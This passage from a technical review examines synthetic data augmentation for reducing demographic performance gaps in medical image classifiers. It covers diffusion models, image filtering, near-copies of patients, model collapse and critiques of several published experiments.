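This holds because the generator works only from the training set and random numbers, and random numbers contain nothing about patients.

The inequality limits how much information there is, but a classifier may not be using all of it. A classifier trained on few images may learn an erratic boundary between malignant and benign, and adding plausible variations of those images can smooth it. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but expect it to be small. They cite two studies in which bootstrapped augmentation did about as well as oversampling and SMOTE, or modestly better.

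Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, work out when synthetic positives can improve a model's ranking of cases. Adding them gives the rare label more weight but also mixes approximate examples in with the real ones. If the model is flexible enough to represent the correct ranking, that ranking is already the target of ordinary training. More examples may then reduce variance, but they can't improve the target, and the generator's errors may distort it. If the model is too simple to represent the correct ranking, ordinary training fits the common label at the expense of the rare one. Extra weight on the rare label can then improve the ranking, whereas moving the cut-off leaves the ranking unchanged. In the simulations, the improvement did not rise steadily with the amount of synthetic data.

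Experiments with images suggest that smoothing can matter more than Kulynych and colleagues expect. They attribute the success of *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) to external images. That explanation fits the skin-condition task, in which the classifier's labelled images came from the United States and the generator also learned from unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia. But in the chest X-ray task, the generator and the classifier learned from the same 201,055 images, and the synthetic images still improved results on another institution's X-rays, although a generator with 1,000 images from a group would have far less data to learn from.

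Another experiment tested whether more images from the same source keep helping. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, trained a generator on the same 8,012 skin-lesion images used to train the classifier. They measured F2, a score from 0 to 1 that counts missed cases more heavily than false alarms, and averaged it over seven diagnoses. Adding 8,012 synthetic images, drawn at random within each diagnosis, raised the score from 0.515 to 0.556, while adding 20,000 gave 0.555. The 0.515 score comes from a single training run, but the lack of further improvement is consistent with the first batch smoothing the classifier and further images adding nothing new.

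A generator can also combine features it learned from different groups. If its training images show malignant lesions mostly in group A, and group B's skin mostly around benign lesions, it can still produce malignant lesions on group B's skin. These images are accurate only if malignant lesions look the same in both groups. *CAMEO* (2026) rejects generators for dark skin because the images that would show how lesions look there are the ones that are missing. It instead uses a rule that keeps each lesion pixel for pixel and replaces the surrounding skin with an artificial texture in one of the six skin types of the standard Fitzpatrick scale. This avoids inventing lesions but relies on a similar assumption, because a lesion photographed on light skin keeps its colours when the skin around it is made darker.

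An external source helps only if it contains the missing information. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) took Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures from the web, fine-tuned it on 1,407 images of lesions on darker skin, and generated 808 more. The web pictures include plenty of dark skin but presumably few close-ups of melanomas on it, so most of what the generator learned about such lesions must have come from the 1,407 images. Before relying on an outside model for group B, developers should ask how many images of malignant lesions from B were in its training data.

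### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of these image generators are diffusion models. During training, the program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step t and a description c of the original, and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference

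‖ε − prediction(x_t, t, c)‖².

To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts which part is noise and the program removes a little of it, until an image remains. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used 400 steps in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*. Each image starts from different noise, so one description can produce many images.

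The description lets developers ask for a particular cell. Moroianu and colleagues used a line of text giving the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings. Watanabe and colleagues used sex, age group, skin type, lesion size and diagnosis. Ktena and colleagues compared generators that received only the diagnosis with others that also received an attribute such as the patient's sex or the hospital.

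Developers can make the images follow the description more closely through guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise with and without the description, and the program enlarges the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without c + w · (prediction with c − prediction without c).

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Larger values make the requested features more pronounced but the images less varied. Watanabe and colleagues used w = 4, while Kumarasinghe and colleagues tried values from 1 to 3. Because the description includes the group, strong guidance can exaggerate whatever distinguishes that group in the training images.

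### Drawing images for each cell

The simplest plan is to request the same number of images for every cell. *DermDiff* (2025) generated 10,000 benign and 10,000 malignant images for each of three skin tones. Half of these images are malignant, a far higher share than among patients, so a classifier trained on them will overestimate risk and need recalibration. Ktena and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling each value of the attribute equally often but keeping the diagnoses in their original proportions.

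From each radiologist's report in their training set, Moroianu and colleagues wrote eight requests for synthetic examples, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic categories. They also varied the age by up to five years. Every finding therefore appeared equally often with each combination, so neither race nor sex could predict a diagnosis in the requests.

Generated images may also contain traces of the generator, such as an unusual texture. If developers generate only malignant images for group B, a classifier can learn to associate the texture with cancer, as it could with the blue tint of a new clinic's camera. *CAMEO*'s main version avoids this by replacing the skin around both melanomas and benign lesions. For the invented classifier, the safest plan is to generate malignant and benign images in their natural proportions, including some images for group A.

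### Filtering out faulty images

A generator's output doesn't always match the description. Moroianu and colleagues ran each synthetic X-ray through existing classifiers for sex, race and age. If the result didn't match the description, the program regenerated the image up to three times before discarding the request. It discarded 58,558 of 623,712 requests, or 9.4%, almost all because the race didn't match.

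The overall figure hides how unevenly the failures fell. The design implies an equal number of requests for each racial or ethnic category, about 155,928, which makes it possible to work out how many failed:

| | Real X-rays | Synthetic X-rays kept | Requests discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,728 | 0.1% |
| Black | 13,685 | 155,653 | 0.2% |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,870 | less than 0.1% |
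| Asian | 2,452 | 97,903 | 37% |

More than a third of the requests for the group with the fewest real images produced no accepted image. Moroianu and colleagues think the failures on race arose because X-rays show no direct signs of race and because the generator's training data was very unbalanced. The race classifier may also have been less accurate for Asian patients. Developers should therefore count rejections by group and have people review a sample of the rejected images.

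If developers use the current skin-lesion classifier to check whether synthetic images of group B look malignant, they will tend to discard the kinds of lesion it already misses, which are the ones most needed for training.

Doctors can judge the images instead. Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Nagi and colleagues in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each synthetic image. Adding only the approved images to the training data produced a better classifier than adding all of the synthetic images or none. The gain was largest for patients with dark skin, but there were only seven such patients. *Doctor Approved* (2025) uses expert feedback to fine-tune the generator itself to prefer medically accurate images over inaccurate ones.

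Automatic quality scores are cheaper but less dependable. The most common, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), uses a network trained on everyday photographs to turn generated and real images into lists of numbers, then measures how far apart the statistics of the two sets are. A lower FID is better. Kumarasinghe and colleagues tested 16 automatic scores by using each one to choose 8,012 images from a pool of 275,472, then training a classifier on only those images. No score was best for every diagnosis. Choosing images by FID rather than at random raised the classifier's F2 score by 0.13 for vascular lesions but brought no measurable gain for dermatofibromas, benign growths with only 92 real training images.

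Different scores can also rank different groups' images as worst. In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), FID was worst for dark skin, at 108, compared with 103 for light skin and 88 for medium. A related measure, the Kernel Inception Distance, was best for dark skin, at 0.016, compared with 0.039 for light and 0.032 for medium. Kumarasinghe and colleagues estimate that FID needs roughly 2,000 real images for a sound comparison, twice as many as group B has. A better test is whether the images improve a classifier's performance on real patients from the group.

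### Generating tables

Developers can also generate rows of a table, such as patient records. Many tabular generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces records, another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, compared three such generators on records of intensive-care patients. Many subgroups defined by age, sex and race had a larger or smaller share of the synthetic records than of the real ones. The researchers measured the mismatch with

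log(share of synthetic records / share of real records),

which is zero when the shares agree. If group B made up 10% of the real records and 5% of the synthetic ones, the result would be log(0.5) = −0.69.

To correct such mismatches, Salarian and colleagues add a small number of filtered synthetic records for the underrepresented subgroups before they train the final generator. This improved the demographic balance of the generator's output. Developers who need extra records only for group B can instead request a fixed number for each cell. This sets each cell's share, but the records may still be unrealistic. Simple rules can catch some errors, such as a discharge date before the admission date.

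### Two routes from imbalance to a gap

How many examples to generate depends on how the imbalance causes the gap. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, describe two ways imbalance can make true positive rates unequal, even when the training set is very large. The classifier in their analysis doesn't use a case's group as an input, and it flags a case if at least half of the similar training cases are positive.

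The first route is a difference in how common positives are in each group. Suppose half of A's training cases are positive but only a fifth of B's. The odds of a positive are then 1:1 in A and 1:4 in B, a ratio of 4. If developers add positive cases from B until the shares match, the odds for a case with features x are multiplied by

1 + (4 − 1) · ω(x),

where ω(x) is B's share of the positives that resemble x. If all of them come from B, the odds quadruple. A case with odds of 1:3, or a probability of 25%, would move to 4:3, or 57%, and the classifier would now flag it. If none of them come from B, nothing changes. The shortage of positives from B therefore costs B more true positives than A, as long as B supplies more than its usual share of the positives just below the cut-off.

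The second route is group size. Suppose lesions with a certain appearance are equally common in both groups, but 80% of them are malignant in B and only 30% in A. With 90% of the training images from A, the share of malignant lesions among them is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35,

so the classifier does not flag them. With equal numbers from each group the share is 0.55, and it does. This catches more cancers in B but causes false alarms in A, where 70% of these lesions are benign. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap grows at least in proportion to the amount by which A's share exceeds one half.

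If an appearance means the same thing in both groups, there is no second route, and the shortage of images from B matters only because the classifier has too few of them to learn from. In the invented classifier example, the same share of images is malignant in both groups, which also rules out the first route.

### Filling every cell equally

As a benchmark, Ma and colleagues study full balancing, which raises every cell to the size of the largest. If 20% of each group's images are again malignant, full balancing requires these additions:

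| | Real | Synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, group A | 1,800 | 5,400 | 7,200 |
| Benign, group A | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 |
| Malignant, group B | 200 | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| Benign, group B | 800 | 6,400 | 7,200 |

There would be 35 synthetic images for every real malignant image from B, so any fault in the generator would greatly affect what the classifier learns about cancer in that group.

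Ma and colleagues measure the generator's error in each cell by the total variation distance between synthetic and real cases, which runs from 0 to 1. The overall error ε weights each cell by its number of synthetic examples. If the error were 0.02 for malignant images from A, 0.2 for malignant images from B and 0.1 for benign images from B, then

ε = (5,400 × 0.02 + 7,000 × 0.2 + 6,400 × 0.1) / 28,800 ≈ 0.075.

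About two thirds of this comes from the malignant images of group B. The generator has the fewest real images to learn from in the cell that needs the most synthetic ones.

The paper proves that when the four cells are weighted equally, the error rate of the best classifier for the synthetic mix is at most 2ε higher than that of the best possible classifier. Here the difference could be as large as 15 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak. A second theorem shows that full balancing narrows the gap by at least the sum of the effects of the imbalances it removes, minus a penalty proportional to √ε. Developers would have to cut the generator's error by three quarters to halve this penalty. They can't measure most of the quantities in this theorem, so they can use it to understand what a fix depends on but not to predict whether a particular fix will work.

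With a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding synthetic cases is the same as giving the real ones larger weights. Any advantage over reweighting must come from filling sparse regions with plausible new cases or from an external source. Extra synthetic cases also can't replace real ones. As the data grow, the gap approaches that of an ideal balanced classifier. The error in this approximation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n counts only the real examples, and the generator's error adds to it. Even the ideal classifier may have a gap above zero, because balancing doesn't change how hard B's malignant lesions are to recognise.

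### Choosing the amount for each cell

Full balancing is rarely the best plan, so Ma and colleagues propose a search called ACASA, short for Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation. It works as follows:

1. Split the real training data into several parts. Hold out each part in turn and train a generator on the rest.
2. Start with no synthetic data, then try adding or removing some in one cell at a time.
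3. For each option, train a classifier and measure its gap and accuracy on the real data held out.
4. Discard options that lower accuracy by more than a set limit, and choose the one with the smallest gap.
5. Repeat until no option narrows the gap by a minimum amount, even after trying nearby combinations. Then retrain the generator and the classifier on all the training data.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative cases from A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative cases from B. The classifier was a logistic regression, and the test set held equal numbers from each cell. These are averages over 200 runs:

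| Method | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 28.0 | 61.9 | 0.771 |
| Full balancing by reweighting | 23.6 | 73.5 | 0.792 |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6 | 0.813 |
| ACASA with reweighting | 16.7 | 73.1 | 0.806 |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3 | 0.821 |

Full balancing gave every cell the same weight with either technique, so the difference between those two rows comes from the new cases. SMOTE uses no outside data, yet it raised the AUROC by 0.02 more than reweighting did, which is direct evidence of smoothing. The size of the effect may not carry over to other data, because some simulated features contained extreme values, which reweighting magnifies and SMOTE's interpolation softens. Synthetic data also gave unstable results when real cases were very scarce, in separate simulations that reduced B to as few as 60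 of 6,000 cases.

The real-data test used COMPAS, a set of records of US defendants, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. Averaged over 100 random splits, full balancing narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly through its first change. A diffusion model did about as well as SMOTE, which fits the argument that a more elaborate generator cannot extract much more from the same records. When the researchers then set separate cut-offs for men and women to limit the remaining gap, full balancing sometimes performed worse than the unbalanced data, while ACASA did better than both.

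ACASA needs two changes for a problem like the skin-lesion classifier. First, developers could add a separate limit on group A's true positive rate, because ACASA minimises the gap between the groups, and the gap can shrink because A does worse. If malignant lesions from A make up 18% of all cases, an accuracy limit of one point would still let the classifier miss another 5.6% of them. Second, the search compares too many options for so few cases. With 200 malignant lesions from B, the measured true positive rate has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone, ten times the minimum improvement of 0.3 points in the simulations. Developers would probably learn more by testing a few widely spaced amounts, each with several seeds.

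### Caricatures and faint attributes

Kulynych and colleagues cite a warning by Kapania and colleagues (2025) that synthetic data may produce "caricatures" of minority groups. A generator may reproduce the features most typical of a group and omit the variation among its members. A classifier could then do well on typical cases but miss unusual ones.

If classifiers recognise the group more easily in synthetic examples than in real ones, that can be a sign of caricature. Moroianu and colleagues found this pattern in X-rays, though they did not interpret it as caricature. Existing classifiers identified sex correctly in 97% of real images and 100% of synthetic ones, and race in 95% of real images and 98% of synthetic ones. Diseases were harder to recognise in the synthetic images, where the average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.88 in real ones. The synthetic images may therefore exaggerate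 features associated with sex and race and show signs of disease too weakly. Errors in real patients' records could explain part of the difference for sex and race.

Developers can lower the guidance and compare the variety of the synthetic images with that of real ones in the same cell. For group B's malignant lesions, a dermatologist could count the distinct types in 100 synthetic images and in 100 real ones.

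The opposite fault is that the attribute barely shows in the synthetic images. Watanabe and colleagues trained a generator on about 500,000 skin-lesion images and used it to generate images of all six Fitzpatrick skin types, but the skin did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI. They note that brightness is also an unreliable guide to skin type in real photographs, because it depends on lighting and camera settings. But another of their results suggests that the attribute was faint. One melanoma classifier's highest and lowest true positive rates across skin types were 34 percentage points apart on real images and 13 points apart on synthetic ones. Chance could explain part of this difference if some of the real groups were small.

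Poor labels can cause this fault. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* selected its dark-skin images with the Individual Typology Angle, a formula that estimates skin tone from pixel colours. *DermDiff* found that this kind of estimate worked well only for lighter skin. A generator trained on unreliable skin-tone labels learns only a weak connection between labels and images. To check for this, developers can ask a trained skin-tone grader to assess a shuffled sample of real and synthetic images without seeing the requested type.

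### Near-copies of real patients

A generator can also reproduce a training image almost exactly. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2023), who extracted more than a thousand training images from diffusion models, and Dar and colleagues (2025), who found that models for several types of medical imaging had memorised about 37% of patient scans. Such copying is more likely with small datasets, so a generator trained on only 200 malignant lesions from group B may reveal those patients' images. Adding a near-copy to the training data also helps the classifier no more than counting the original twice.

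Developers can find near-copies by comparing each synthetic image with the most similar real one. Kumarasinghe and colleagues used a network to turn images into lists of numbers, measured similarity on a scale that goes up to 1, and removed images above a threshold. They chose the threshold using pairs of real photographs. Among the 117,751 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90, 776 showed the same lesion photographed twice, which is roughly what a near-copy would look like.

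At a threshold of 0.97, 96% of the flagged pairs showed the same lesion, but the filter caught only 10% of such pairs and removed 7 of the 275,472 synthetic images. At 0.90, it removed 36,929 images, most of which probably only resembled a real patient's lesion. The 0.90 threshold had no measurable effect on the classifier's performance, so removing too many images makes sense when synthetic ones are plentiful.

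Quality filters can weaken this protection. Images selected by FID were closer to the training images than randomly selected ones were, because it is hard to select for realism without also selecting for resemblance to particular real images. This closeness does not prove copying, because new photographs of real patients were about as close to the training images as the FID-selected images were.

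### Repeated training on generated data

Problems can build up when developers train a generator on the output of an earlier one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that rare cases disappear first, and that after many rounds the output has little variety left.

For example, suppose 3 of group B's 1,000 images show a rare form of melanoma, and a perfect generator draws 1,000 new images in the same proportions. On average, 3 of the new images will show the rare form, but by chance the number may be 5, 1 or 0. If each later generator is also perfect but is trained only on the previous one's 1,000 images, the probability that the rare form has vanished is about 5% after one round, 39% after five and 60% after ten. Once it has vanished, no later generator can reproduce it. Real generators also make errors, which can speed up the loss.

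Small groups are especially at risk when models train on synthetic data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot followed models over many generations and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the first dataset was unbiased. They counteracted this by choosing training batches that represented the groups fairly.

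The main reply is that collapse depends on discarding the real data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found that a language model deteriorated only slightly if each round kept 10% of the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. For linear regression, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its first-round value if they accumulate.

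This reduces the concern about average error more than the concern about rare cases. After nine rounds of adding 1,000 synthetic images each, the three real images of the rare melanoma would still be in the dataset, but among 10,000 images instead of 1,000. Developers can avoid the problem by marking every synthetic image as such and training each new generator for group B only on real images.

### Diversity in place of consent

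One of the two risks of synthetic data that Whitney and Norman (2024) describe in *Real Risks of Fake Data* is "diversity-washing", where a dataset looks diverse because a generator has filled in the missing groups, giving developers and the public false confidence. With 8,000 synthetic images added, the invented training set would hold 9,000 images from each group, but those from group B would still come from at most 1,000 real images. Developers should report how many real people each group's examples come from, as well as the number of examples.

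The second is a way around consent. A company might take photographs without permission, train a generator on them and then use only the generator's output, which shows nobody in particular. This also makes the misuse harder to trace and punish. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models that it had built from users' photographs. Such an order is harder to enforce when the company used the photographs to train a generator and built the model only from the generator's output.

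A consent form for group B should therefore mention that the data may be used to train generators, which could produce near-copies of it. Using synthetic data also does not exempt European developers from the rules on sensitive attributes, because a generator that produces images for a chosen ethnic group has to learn from real images labelled with ethnicity, and those labels fall under the same law.

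## Experiments that added synthetic data

In medicine, adding synthetic images has usually improved classifiers' results on real patients and has often narrowed gaps between groups. In experiments with everyday photographs, real images have usually worked better than synthetic ones. The two sets of studies make different comparisons, and few of the medical studies count all the real images used to train the generator.

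### Tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs

Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran the first large demonstration. They trained classifiers for three medical tasks, with five seeds for each version. They also tested on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a place, device or population that the labelled training data did not cover.

The tissue task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from hospitals that stain tissue differently. The researchers made two of the three training hospitals rare by keeping only 100 or 1,000 of their labelled images. The generator also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled images from the three hospitals. When half of the classifier's training images were synthetic, accuracy rose and the gap between the best- and worst-served hospitals shrank by at least 20 percentage points.

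The best classifier's accuracy on slides from a new hospital was 48.5% higher than the baseline's when all the labelled images were available for training. This is a relative gain, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the baseline scored at most 67% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Besides synthetic images, the best classifier used random colour changes, which imitate different stains with little compute. It was only 3.2% better than a classifier that used colour changes without synthetic images.

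For chest X-rays, training only on synthetic images gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. On X-rays from another institution, the average AUROC for five conditions was 5.2% higher than the baseline's, and the gap between men and women was 44.6% smaller. The researchers gave this generator only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex, so they didn't deliberately produce more images of either sex. The gap probably narrowed because varied images smoothed the classifier, not because the mix of patients changed.

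The skin task most resembles the invented example. The classifier sorted photographs into 27 conditions, including three types of skin cancer. In the most unbalanced version, at most 100 training images came from the rarer sex. Adding synthetic images, with both sexes equally represented, raised the true positive rate for the cancers by 27.3% on American patients and by 63.5% on Australian ones. It also narrowed the gap between men and women in Australia, whereas oversampling narrowed it only slightly.

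However, the skin generator had also learned from unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia, the populations in the two out-of-distribution tests. The other arms of the ablation did not use these photographs. The 63.5% therefore combines the benefit of generating images with that of having pictures from the test populations. The researchers could have separated these effects by adding an arm in which the classifier learned directly from the unlabelled photographs, through a task that needs no diagnoses. The X-ray result does not have this problem because neither the generator nor the classifier saw images from the institution used for the test.

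### Four ways to use the same synthetic X-rays

Moroianu and colleagues compared four ways of training a classifier with their generator, RoentGen-v2. One arm used only the 66,760 real training images, which came from a Boston hospital's collection called MIMIC. Another used only the 565,154 synthetic images, and a third mixed the two sets. In the last arm, the classifier trained first on the synthetic images (pretraining) and then on the real ones (fine-tuning). The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight labels:

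| Test set | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (Boston) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (California) | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining gave the best result on every test set, although its lead over mixing on CheXpert could be due to chance. Mixing helped on three of the four outside collections but not on MIMIC itself. Its benefit levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images, or roughly five for every real one.

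The gaps changed less consistently. The next table gives the difference in AUROC between the best- and worst-served subgroups, which the researchers defined by sex and race or by sex and age:

| Test set | Subgroups | Real only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| MIMIC | Sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 |
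| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 |

On MIMIC, results improved significantly for all of the eight groups defined by sex and race except Asian women. Asian patients had the fewest real and synthetic images, and the test set may also have had too few Asian women to detect an improvement. Gaps in underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the classifier calls healthy, shrank on all four collections with enough demographic data, by 19.3% on average.

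The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on synthetic images first, because the classifier trained that way started from scratch and went through two rounds of training, while the other three started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The filter also relied on classifiers already trained on real X-rays, so some outside information may have entered the synthetic set. No arm used synthetic images with the original demographic mix, so the results can't show whether the demographic balance mattered.

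A pretrained classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match the baseline trained on all 66,760. But the generator had been trained on the full training set, so a hospital with only 10,000 X-rays could not have reproduced this result by itself.

### Better accuracy, weaker evidence on gaps

In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested mixing synthetic and real X-rays with seven types of classifier. They generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each of 14 labels, and added them to three real collections. The AUROC rose by 0.023 to 0.031 on CheXpert, 0.008 to 0.059 on MIMIC and 0.030 to 0.066 on NIH. Some of this gain could come from the mixed training set being larger than the real one, but that can't explain why training only on synthetic images also beat training only on real ones in all 21 comparisons.

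For its main fairness results, the paper compares two types of classifier trained with synthetic images against five other types. It doesn't compare the same classifier with and without synthetic data, so the differences may come from the classifiers themselves. The two had AUROC gaps of 0.013 and 0.014 between racial groups, while the others' gaps ranged from 0.018 to 0.071. But one of the others, CheXAgent, had a slightly smaller gap between age groups than either.

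A supplementary experiment did keep the type of classifier fixed. As the share of synthetic training images rose from 0 to 100%, the racial gap fell from 0.062 to 0.010 and the AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. Only about a tenth of the synthetic images carried demographic information, so demographic balance probably doesn't fully explain these changes. The AUROCs are also much higher than the 0.79 to 0.86 that the same type of classifier reached on real X-rays in the main comparison, which makes the two sets of results hard to reconcile.

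### The real scans behind a hundredfold saving

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested whether demographic balance matters. Their classifiers predicted whether a slice of a chest CT scan showed COVID-19. The researchers generated 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. They measured performance in each of the ten groups formed by two sexes and five age groups, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

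| Training data | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A class-balanced part of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The classifier in the last row used only 1% of the real training slices and still did better than the one that used them all. (In a second comparison, the researchers give its mean as 0.81.) Balance seems to have mattered, because when the synthetic slices copied the unbalanced mix of the real data, the mean was about 0.12 lower, and it stayed below the all-real result even after fine-tuning on every real slice. The low learning rate used for fine-tuning may have limited how far the real data could correct the classifier.

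Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of training, since the third and fifth rows use almost the same data. They argue that the model learns a general representation from the synthetic images and then adjusts its decision boundary using the real ones. This is plausible, but real slices made up only 1.2% of the mixed training set. Ktena and colleagues, by contrast, drew a quarter of the training examples from real data in the skin task and half in the tissue task. Drawing the 500 real slices more often might have worked as well as saving them for last, but none of the 22 versions did this.

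The researchers also describe mixing synthetic data with 500 real slices as harmful. The classifier trained on that mix did worse than the one trained on all 58,499 real slices, but the researchers did not train a classifier on the 500 alone, so mixing might have helped a developer who had no other data. Classifiers trained on mixed data did better than the one trained on all the real slices once the mix included about 20,000 real slices.

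The claimed hundredfold saving leaves out the generator's own training data. The generator had learned from another 62,829 real slices, labelled by sex, age and diagnosis. The full count is

585 + 62,829 = 63,414 real slices,

which is more than the 58,499 used for the baseline. A fairer baseline would train a classifier on the same 63,414 slices, with extra weight on the rare groups. The saving is genuine only for someone who receives a finished generator, for example from a hospital that can't share its scans.

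More seriously, the generator's training slices also appear in the test data. The paper trains the generator on 62,829 slices, its "hold-out" set, and uses the same slices as the real test reference. For its later experiments on synthetic test data, it combines them with 24,969 other slices and splits the total into two test sets, so the generator had been trained on about 72% of that pool.

The synthetic images could therefore pass details of the test patients to the classifier, perhaps as near-copies, while the all-real baseline had no such advantage. Keeping patients separate between the training and test sets doesn't prevent this if the generator is trained on the test set. The researchers leave a search for near-copies to future work. The 0.52 is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment with test patients whose images weren't used to train either the generator or the classifier.

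### Using the generator's training images directly

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an existing image model for five recognition tasks, using either pictures of the right categories generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 or real pictures retrieved from LAION-2B. LAION-2B is a public collection of two billion captioned web pictures, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data came from it. The medical studies did not compare generated pictures with real ones from the generator's data source. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues filtered both sets in the same way and used at least three seeds.

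The task of recognising types of aircraft showed the largest benefit from synthetic images:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

Retrieved pictures did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks, and generated pictures sometimes lowered accuracy. It took about 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated pictures to the full set of retrieved aircraft pictures made the results worse.

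To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved pictures and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. The pictures kept most of their content but gained the generator's artefacts, such as slight blurring. Even the mildest treatment lowered accuracy on the aircraft task, but accuracy on ImageNet's broader categories did not drop much until the treatment was fairly strong. Pictures with strong artefacts were still better for training than fully generated ones, so inaccurate content must also have contributed to the lower accuracy. Some of the generated Airbus A320s, for example, had the wrong number of engines. A synthetic melanoma could have similar errors in its border or colours, which a non-specialist wouldn't notice.

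The study did not measure gaps between groups. Retrieval is also impossible when a generator's training data are secret or private, and web captions are a poor source of diagnoses. Still, developers considering an outside generator for group B should first check whether they can get the relevant real images from its training data.

Images from newer generators can still be worse training data than real photographs. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. For each one, they trained a classifier only on 100,000 generated pictures from 200 ImageNet categories, then tested it on real photographs. Accuracy was lower than with real training pictures, and it generally fell with newer generators. The newer generators follow instructions more closely but tend to produce a narrow range of attractive pictures, with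 less realistic textures.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues improved the results with detailed captions, but they wrote them from real photographs, which developers with a shortage may not have. So far, better general-purpose generators have produced worse results when used without further training, although Ktena and colleagues had expected better generators to improve results. Fine-tuning on medical images, as in the X-ray studies, may counteract the drift towards attractive pictures.

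*SynGallery* (2026) is one clear counterexample to the retrieval result. It trained models to recognise paintings, using either catalogue photographs or synthetic views of the same paintings in a gallery. With 12,403 training images each, the models trained on synthetic views scored 73.47 on a measure of precision, and those trained on photographs scored 67.18. The synthetic views probably did better because they keep the painting accurate while adding angles and surroundings that a catalogue photograph lacks. This extra information comes from an external source, the rules for how a scene looks to a camera. For skin lesions, the closest equivalent would be to vary the lighting and angle of real photographs without changing the lesion.

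### Artefacts in faces and deepfakes

*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models trained only on synthetic faces are less accurate on real ones. Synthetic faces vary too little, both between people and between pictures of the same person. Deepfake detectors, which distinguish manipulated videos from authentic ones, can also overfit to one generator's artefacts. If developers narrow a gap by adding synthetic faces, the improvement may not carry over to real footage. The review doesn't give the size of these effects.

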